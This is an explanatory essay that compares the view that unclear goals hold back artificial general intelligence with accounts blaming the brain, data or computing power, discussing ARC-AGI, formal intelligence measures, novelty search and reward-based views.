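# Unclear goals as the obstacle to artificial general intelligence, compared with accounts that point to the brain, data or computing power

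## What it means to say that something is holding back general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about what still stands in its way. Some blame unclear goals, arguing that nobody can say what such a system should do precisely enough to train, test or instruct it properly. Others blame our limited understanding of how the brain learns, or a shortage of data or computing power. Comparing these answers requires some idea of what goes into a learning system and what it means for one ingredient to hold back the rest.

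### Two definitions of AGI

Whether AI still lacks anything depends on how general intelligence is defined, and two recent definitions lead to opposite answers. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, argue that current large language models (systems trained on text, like those behind ChatGPT) already qualify. They say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual person has either. Johnson, who reported on the essay for the University of California, describes the evidence as a series of tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human by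 text alone. The next is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four scholars think current models have reached the first two tiers, and they note that few humans reach the last.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They take ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, adapt the tests psychologists give to people, and award up to ten points for each ability. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

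Both groups measure machines against an individual human, but they treat gaps in ability differently. Chen and colleagues allow them, because every person has some, while Hendrycks and colleagues deduct points for each one and call a system AGI only if it scores 100. The score of 57 is also a year old and belongs to a model that several others have since surpassed. Even if Chen and colleagues are right that AGI is here, present systems still fall short of the more demanding standard, and the debate over bottlenecks continues over what separates them from it.

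### What a learning system is made from

A system that learns needs four things: an objective, which is the quantity that training pushes it to increase or reduce; a learning method, which changes the system based on its performance; data, or an environment to act in and learn from; and computing power. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) describes the typical case, in which engineers take a model that turns inputs into outputs and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its behaviour approximates the training data. GPT-3, an early large language model, had 175 billion parameters.

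Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that did come next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across a very large body of text. No person has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser relays an explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, of why this seemingly narrow task produces broad abilities: predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about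 the world.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. Say a model writes eight programs for the same exercise and two of them pass a set of automatic tests. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the learning method adjusts the parameters to make the steps behind the two successes more likely. The data does not supply the answers here, so somebody has to provide a verifier to judge each attempt, which can be a test, a program, another model or a person. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it launched in September 2026, credits the system to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), so pretraining and reinforcement learning are both still central to the most advanced work.

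### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. How much it helps depends on how the inputs combine.

Imagine a laboratory whose output depends on data, computing power and clear tasks, a clear task being one for which somebody has stated what success is. The laboratory has 8 units of data, 10 of computing power and 3 of clear tasks. If each unit of output uses up one unit of all three, output equals the scarcest input:

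output = min(8, 10, 3) = 3

Doubling the computing power leaves output at 3, while doubling the clear tasks raises it to 6. If the laboratory found 9 units of clear tasks, output would stop at 8, because data would then be the scarcest input and therefore the bottleneck.

Now let the inputs replace one another freely, so that output is their average:

output = (8 + 10 + 3) / 3 = 7

Doubling the computing power raises output to 10.3, while doubling the clear tasks raises it only to 8. Clear tasks are still the laboratory's scarcest input, but they are no longer a bottleneck, because the laboratory would still produce 6 without any.

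Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero in the first case, infinite in the second, and somewhere in between for intermediate cases. At σ = 0.5, with equal weights, the formula gives 3 / (1/8 + 1/10 + 1/3), or about 5.4.

| How the inputs combine | At the start | Computing power doubled | Clear tasks doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
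| Output equals the scarcest input (σ = 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Inputs replace each other poorly (σ = 0.5) | 5.4 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Output equals the average (σ infinite) | 7 | 10.3 | 8 |

Only the top row has a strict bottleneck. In the middle row, extra computing power still raises output, but even an unlimited amount would raise it no higher than about 6.5. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

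It is an open question which row real AI research belongs in, even for the inputs that are easiest to count. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour and computing power can replace each other. The two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that took account of how large the leading systems had become. Both models used the same data, so the result depends on what one assumes an experiment at the frontier requires.

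Later theoretical work has not closed the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and does not model shortages of computing power for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for shortages of human labour and data, and treats computing power for training models, running them and conducting experiments as three separate inputs, so a laboratory could have plenty of one and be short of another. Clarity about goals is even harder to handle because it has no agreed unit, so arguments about it have to rely on individual cases.

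Bottlenecks also change over time. Bennett takes the rapid gains of recent years as a sign that computing power and data had been the constraint, and argues that the constraint is now how much a system learns from each example and how much energy it uses.

### What is missing, what would help most, and what limits use

An ability can be missing without being the bottleneck, though people often treat the two as the same. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep acquiring and retaining new information. The total still rose by 30 points between the two models, with mathematics going from 4 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7. The best way to raise the score in those years was to work on something other than memory. Because the score is a sum, the gap in memory would stop progress only at 90, once every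 other point had been won. A job that depends on remembering last month's decisions is closer to the top row of the table, and there the same gap could be the bottleneck immediately.

A missing piece does not have to mean a long wait. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning (learning from experience after training ends), memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems, but still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

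A limit on building a capable system also differs from a limit on using one that exists. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, illustrate the difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories, the same model at the same setting scored 98.6%. Training had already produced most of the ability, and the software around the model determined how much of it showed. One could reply that this software is part of the system and that OpenAI had to build it too, so the line between building and using a system is not entirely clear.

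The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared. Most of the failures look like limits on ability, because a human had completed each project from the same brief and input files. Some may instead come from requirements the brief left unstated. For example, evaluators faulted Fable 5's redesigned engagement ring for crude, rounded prongs, and a jeweller might have known without being told that a client would mind them.

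Brand and Burnham (2026), however, caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score on such tests would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. The tasks in these tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas part of the work in a real job is deciding what the task is.

### Four claims about unclear goals

The complaint about unclear goals contains four separate claims, which come from different authors. One hypothetical task is enough to tell them apart. A small charity with three staff and sixty volunteers teaches adults to read, and its trustees want an AI system to run it well for several years.

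According to the unclear-goals account, AGI is late because the field has not defined what it is trying to build. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, which would include running a charity. Hendrycks and colleagues leave specialised working know-how out of their score. Two laboratories could therefore both be pursuing AGI, but only one would have a reason to care whether its system could run a charity.

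The claim about objectives is that nobody knows which training objective would produce general intelligence. An engineer could train a system to predict the text of charity reports or to maximise donations, but would have no good reason to expect either objective to produce the all-round judgement of a capable charity director.

According to the checking claim, AI improves only where success can be checked easily and reliably. The charity's success becomes clear only years later, when there are people who can read who otherwise could not. Training an AI requires thousands of checks, so the results cannot take years to arrive.

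The intent claim is that people cannot build or use capable AI until they can convey what they want from it. The trustees have never decided whether to teach many people a little or a few people properly, so even a brilliant system might run the charity in a way they did not want.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. Everyone could agree on a definition of AGI without learning what to train on. The field may also have found a good objective while its target was still vague, if Agüera y Arcas is right that mastering language opens the way to general ability. The target has stayed vague. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

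Success can be hard to check even when it is clearly defined. On the freelance projects, the standard is simply whether a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A check can also be easy and accurate but miss what people want. The charity can count enrolments every morning, for example, but its trustees may not want it to grow.

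A claim can also be true without identifying the bottleneck. Even if the checking claim is true and reliable checks are scarce, some other input may be scarcer.

### The rival accounts

Each rival account places the shortage in one of the other three inputs. According to the first, the learning method is at fault, and researchers will not find a better one until they understand how the brain learns. According to the second, developers are running short of data, whether text or experience a system could get by acting in the world. According to the third, known methods would be enough with more computing power. This account relies on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used.

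These accounts are harder to separate than the four claims are. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. If he is right, shortages of data and computing power result partly from a wasteful learning method, and a better method would ease both.

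## The argument that a field cannot build what it has not defined

The broadest of the four claims about unclear goals is that AGI is late because AI researchers have never settled what they are trying to build. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives the fullest version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that he hoped would supply a better target. Developers have worked on those puzzles and their successors for seven years, so there is now some evidence on what a defined target achieves.

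### The argument in four premises

Chollet's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A field advances by following a feedback signal, a measure that shows which of two systems is closer to the goal.
2. Nobody can build such a measure without a precise definition of the goal.
3. Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence.
4. Without one, they measure what is easy to measure, usually skill at a particular task, and put their effort into the wrong things.

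Chollet supports the first premise by pointing to contests that gave every team the same task and scoring, such as ImageNet for image recognition and the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. He suggests that AI has succeeded mainly at narrow tasks because those were the only ones for which researchers could say precisely what they wanted.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The psychologists Sternberg and Detterman noted in 1986 that two dozen prominent colleagues had each defined intelligence somewhat differently, and a 2007 survey by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on about 70 definitions.

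Chollet's examples for the fourth come from games. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a strong chess program would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program and very little about human thought. Chollet sees the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of practice it beat top players, but within days of its public release ordinary players found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

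In both cases the developers had a clear target and reached it. The examples therefore support only the conclusion that a clear target produces progress towards that target, which may be the wrong one.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Chollet himself compares intelligence with physical fitness, an informal idea that does not reduce to any single factor. Coaches still make athletes fitter without a definition, by timing their runs and counting their sit-ups. AI researchers could likewise use many different tests and try to raise all the scores. Chollet replies that tests of people work because human abilities are correlated. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, and so probably learns other things well too. A chess program may have no ability beyond chess, so we learn much less about it from a high score. This is a good reason to choose tests for machines more carefully,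 but it does not show that choosing them requires an exact definition.

Legg and Veness (2011) make a more modest version of the claim in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They write that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the search for generally intelligent machines will lack reliable ways to measure progress. The field could still progress even so. Unclear goals are a bottleneck only if the lack of a definition also slows the work itself.

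### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring skill

Chollet's remedy is to measure how efficiently a system learns, rather than how well it performs. He argues that developers can make a system more skilled at a task without improving how it learns, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. His extreme case is a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any given video game well, but almost nothing in it would help with a different game.

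He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Simplified, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how far the solution differs from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

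Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A program that kept both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. That program is longer than the simple rule, and it needs the extra length to handle new cases.

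In a made-up example of the formula, systems A and B both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. A needs experience of 0.2 and B needs 0.6. A's result is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and B's is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. A counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although an ordinary performance test would show no difference between them.

Some critics accept that efficiency is part of intelligence but not that it is the whole. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition leaves open whether success on tasks that people set is enough for general intelligence.

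Chollet wants a definition that researchers can use. He does not claim to have found the one true definition, and he says he is not seeking broad agreement. This changes the argument, because a single laboratory with a useful definition could then make progress while everyone else went on disagreeing. The obstacle would be the lack of a good target, and agreement would matter only as a way to spread one.

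### A precise definition that nobody can compute

The field already had a precise definition when Chollet wrote. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal summary of what psychologists had said, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

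The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, the program or person that chooses the actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward above 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
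- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

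Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess, but its total would be very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue would do badly everywhere else. A crude program that only recorded which actions had earned rewards would score higher, because it could pick up simple patterns in a great many environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K for an environment requires knowing that no shorter program describes it. Some shorter programs will keep running without producing anything, and no general method can tell which of them would eventually finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition rather than a test. They suggest that a practical test could sample environments at random and use a computable stand-in for K, and Legg and Veness later attempted such an approximation.

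Even a good approximation would make a questionable target for developers. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents. They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights also favour environments with short descriptions, whether or not those environments matter to anyone. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. A laboratory that trained for a high Υ might get a system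 that was excellent at small abstract games but poor at the work people want done.

Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, because it too relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which it uses to measure priors, experience and difficulty. But the two definitions differ on how to judge a machine thatAnswers from a stored table. Legg and Hutter say it makes no difference to them whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers. Under Chollet's definition, the table would have almost no intelligence, because all of its skill was there from the start. Both definitions are exact, so vagueness cannot be the only source of the field's disagreement. People also want different things from an intelligent system, and more mathematics will not resolve that difference.

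### Deutsch's argument that nobody can write the specification

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, the physicist and quantum computing pioneer David Deutsch doubts that anyone could specify a general intelligence the way programmers specify other software. In an abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that AGI research had made no progress in six decades because of mistaken philosophy. He thinks the defining ability of people, and of any AGI, is to create new explanations, and that researchers cannot program this ability until they understand how it works.

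His argument begins with ordinary software, such as a program that converts temperatures from one scale to another. The programmer can state beforehand which outputs are correct. If the program instead had to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, the programmer could list acceptable explanations and require the program to produce one. But anyone able to write that list would already have made the discovery, so the program would create nothing new.

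A programmer might instead let programs evolve, keeping those that come closest to passing a Turing test. Deutsch answers that only something that can think can judge such a test. An automatic judge would itself have to be an AGI, which the programmer would have to build first.

Deutsch (2019) concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that developers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. An AGI asked to play chess could decide to invent a different game, and no fixed test of its outputs could allow for that. Deutsch and Chollet both think researchers have misunderstood what they are trying to build. Chollet proposes a better measure, whereas Deutsch expects testing during development to do more harm than good.

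The dark matter example fails to distinguish knowing an answer from checking one. Astronomers have measured how galaxies rotate, and they can compare a proposed explanation with those measurements even if none of them had thought of it. A programmer could therefore ask for an explanation that fits the data without having to supply it.

A good explanation must do more than fit the data, though. Legg and Hutter give an example from intelligence tests, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious rule, 2k, where k is the position in the sequence, gives 10 as the next number. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. Choosing between them requires a further standard, such as simplicity, and nobody can compute the exact measure of simplicity that Legg and Hutter use. A program would also need a way to find promising explanations among the enormous number of possible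 ones. Deutsch is right that no complete list of correct answers is available, but developers may not need one if they have a partial check good enough to learn from.

His point about the Turing test has held up less well. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that language models had passed. Thinking judges were needed to run the test, but training the models did not require them. Developers had trained such models mainly to predict human writing, without an automatic judge that scored how human each conversation seemed. The writing took the place of a specification, because every passage was an example of what a person might say next.

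Deutsch could accept this result and still deny that the models think. In 2019 he wrote that keeping a judge unsure for longer gives no reason to think a program is closer to being a person. Chollet also rejects the Turing test as a goal, because it leaves the definition of intelligence to judges who have no clear definition themselves. But the result removes one of Deutsch's reasons for believing that training cannot produce an ability nobody knows how to specify.

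### The ARC-AGI tests as a trial of the claim

If the lack of a good target was holding AI back, supplying one should have helped. Chollet's first set of puzzles, published in 2019, comes closest to testing this. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new grid and has three attempts to construct its partner exactly. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic notions such as objects, small numbers, symmetry and purpose. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

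At the time, he judged that no existing machine-learning technique could make progress on the puzzles, while people could solve most of them without practice. Machines can now solve most of them too. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and in July 2026 it verified 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Some of the early success came from running systems with far more computing power, so the designers made the second version, released in 2025, harder to beat that way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. That score does not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

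Accuracy also turned out to be a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet had defined it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, compared cost with performance and found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, a difference that should matter a great deal under his definition.

The third version adds efficiency to the score. It replaces the grids with small games, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the score depends on how many moves a system needs to solve a game it has never seen. A system beats the test if, averaged over all the private games, it needs no more moves than people do. The designers chose the number of moves as a single proxy for data, time, computing power and risk. This makes people and machines easy to compare, but a system can use a great deal of computing power between moves without losing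 points. The measure also leaves out everything the system learned before the test, which Chollet's formula would count as priors.

When the third version of ARC Prize's test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%, according to ARC Prize. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, and its best score with software that preserved its reasoning was 99.9%. OpenAI announced that its model had saturated the test, while ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' models. The two organisations could disagree about whether the model had reached the target, even though the target was defined down to the number of moves, because the definition did not specify what counted as the system being tested.

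A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months fits the idea that a clear target speeds progress, but does not establish it. Developers were also improving the models in many other ways, and nobody knows how the same models would have scored without the test as a target. Scores on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index also rose, but the best system still scores 15.8%. Both tests have a defined target, so having one cannot explain the large gap between their scores.

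Reaching the target has also not settled whether AGI has arrived. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. In 2019, Chollet had suggested that a system able to solve his puzzles as well as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he warned that this was highly speculative and might prove entirely wrong. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 98.5% on the first version of the puzzles. Fable 5 is also the model that scored 15.8% on freelance projects. The comparison is not entirely fair to Chollet, because those projects require professional knowledge that his puzzles deliberately leave out, but it does show that a model can master the puzzles and still fail at most of the freelance projects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the risk that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind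 of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### Whether the field should drop the target or replace it

In 2025, after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone and that looking for one is a mistake. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had exploded, and its use soon had consequences for the war. They see no level of AI ability that would be as obvious or have such immediate effects, because the effects depend on how businesses and governments put a system to use, which takes decades. On this view, AGI has many definitions because people care about what it would do to the world but have to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely linked to those effects.

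If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the lack of a definition cannot be delaying AGI, because there is no single thing to define. Chollet partly agrees. He regards general intelligence as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, and thinks pursuing it in any absolute sense is unsound. His case for better measures still holds, because developers can need to measure progress even if they don't believe there is a final goal.

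Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to keep a common target but change it. The paper's four authors include Yann LeCun, a long-standing advocate of AI that learns a model of how the world works. They agree with Chollet that precise measurement drives progress. They argue that a useful goal must be achievable, self-consistent and possible to assess, and that the popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these conditions.

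They argue that definitions based on human ability, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, are inconsistent because people are not general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily, and he seems good only in comparison with other people. They also argue that nobody could assess OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, without testing an ever-growing list of jobs. They reject definitions that cover every possible problem as unachievable, since a system with limited resources cannot be good at everything.

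Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree more about whether "general" should describe an ideal learner or an actual one than about what brains can do.

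Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as the replacement. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns something new. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, and doubt that one system could be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry. The ARC-AGI results give that view little support, since general-purpose models achieved the high scores on the first and third versions. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that many such models are specialised internally, because they send different inputs to different groups of parameters.

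The new definition is close to Chollet's and, like his, does not specify which tasks matter. Speed of learning cannot be measured until someone does. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the target to tasks that have "utility", but say that they have not defined the word and that the choice between economic value, social agreement or some other standard hardly affects their argument. The choice would affect a developer's work a good deal, because a laboratory that measured utility by market value would test its systems on different tasks from one that measured it by what voters thought important. The two laboratories could then reach different conclusions about which system was closer to the goal.

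## The argument that nobody knows what to train a general intelligence to do

A laboratory that has settled on a target still needs a training objective that the learning method can compute repeatedly, and even an exact definition of intelligence may not supply one. According to this argument, nobody knows which objective would produce general intelligence. Clune (2019) sets out the reasoning in *AI-GAs*, but he does not conclude that AGI is out of reach. He wanted researchers to try a different route.

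### Why a reward for intelligence might fail

Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming, thought that most researchers were trying to discover the parts of intelligence one at a time. There might be hundreds of parts, and somebody would then have to fit them together. He proposed instead building a program that learns how to make an intelligent system. Part of the program would invent the environments in which the system trains and the reward for success in each. He cited evolution as a precedent, because it began with very simple organisms and produced the human mind.

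The part that invents environments has to learn which ones are worth inventing, so it needs a reward of its own. Clune thinks it is unrealistic to use the obvious one, rewarding it whenever the systems it trains become more generally intelligent, because somebody would first have to define intelligence and find a way to measure it. Chollet hoped to remove that difficulty.

Even if Chollet had removed it, the reward would still be flat in many places, meaning that nearly all early attempts would get the same score. Clune borrows an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria score zero, so the breeder has no basis for choosing among them.

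Clune worries even more about cases where the score does vary but leads the system in the wrong direction. Small improvements can lead a system to a mediocre solution from which every further small change makes the score worse. He sees the same problem in the history of technology. Paying engineers to build devices that heated food a little faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came out of work on radar.

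Even if the whole field agreed on a definition of intelligence, the reward used in training could still be flat or misleading, so the objective could still be the obstacle to general intelligence.

The bacteria example is less persuasive now than it was in 2019. Clune says that an IQ test gives no signal until the test-taker is as intelligent as a human child, but current models score far above zero on many tests of general ability, including the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so a developer can see which of two models is ahead. Clune also accepted that training directly for a chosen task can work when a system has little left to learn. His argument was about systems that start from almost nothing, and developers now start with more capable ones. The risk of a misleading reward has not diminished in the same way, because a score can rise for a long time before it gets stuck.

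### A maze in which getting closer leads to a dead end

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, showed how a sensible reward can mislead. They simulated a robot in a maze, with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit, and a small neural network to steer it. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many such networks, copied the ones with the highest scores, made random changes to the copies and tried again, for up to 250,000 trials. In the ordinary version of the experiment the score was

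f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the exit when its time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

A robot that reaches the exit gets the highest possible score, so the reward expresses exactly what the experimenters want. But the mazes have dead ends that run close to the exit. If b is 300, a robot stuck in a dead end 20 units from the exit scores 280. Another robot has started along the correct route, which at first leads away from the exit, and it scores 150 because it stops 150 units from the exit. The algorithm copies the robot in the dead end and discards the one on the correct route.

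In a second version, Lehman and Stanley ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. They called this novelty search. The novelty of a finishing point x was its average distance from the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including earlier ones that the algorithm had kept on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest points. A dead end soon fills up with finishing points, so robots that finish there score lower and lower. The algorithm checked whether a robot had reached the exit only so that the search could end once one had. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores.

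| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring at random. On the medium maze it always succeeded, but needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked further than those rewarded for distance.

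Distance along the corridors would have been a better reward than straight-line distance from the exit, because it would have fallen steadily all the way there. But the experimenters would have needed to know the route to write that reward, and nobody knows the route to general intelligence. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalizes this, claiming that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its gradient (the direction in which the score improves) reveals about how to reach it. A few mazes and a walking robot are weak evidence for such a broad rule. The experiments also evolved very small networks, using a method unlike the one that trains today's language models.

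Novelty search has its own weakness, as the bottom row of the table shows. With two walls removed, robots could leave the maze and wander into empty space, where there was always somewhere new to stop, and almost none of them learned the way to the exit. Even in the closed mazes, the method relied on the experimenters' choice of how to measure novelty. They used a robot's final position because that was what they cared about. If they had used the number of turns instead, they might have bred robots that spun in place in many different ways.

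Clune's preferred alternative has the same difficulty. He wants programs that generate new challenges and solutions indefinitely, and hopes that general intelligence will eventually appear among the solutions. He and his colleagues built a small example, POET, in which simulated robots cross obstacle courses. Once a robot can handle a course, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course and keeps it only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for every robot. POET also moves robots between courses, and a robot trained on one course often did better on another than the robot that had got stuck there.

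Clune's approach does not require a definition of general intelligence, since he expects people to know it when they see it. But POET's courses could vary only in their hills, gaps and tree stumps, so no robot could have learned chess from them. A program that could generate any environment would need a reward that favors the ones worth learning from. Clune calls the choice of that reward a wide open question.

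### The reply that almost any reward would do

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the choice of reward much less importance. The paper came from four researchers then at DeepMind, including Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They hypothesise that intelligence and the abilities that go with it serve to maximise reward in a complex environment. On this view, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs no separate rewards for the abilities this requires: perception to find good nuts, planning to decide where to hide them, memory to recover them, and enough social intelligence to mislead thieves.

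They also suggest that many rewards would lead to similar abilities. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It could start by learning to recognise and pick up pebbles. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, or found a company.

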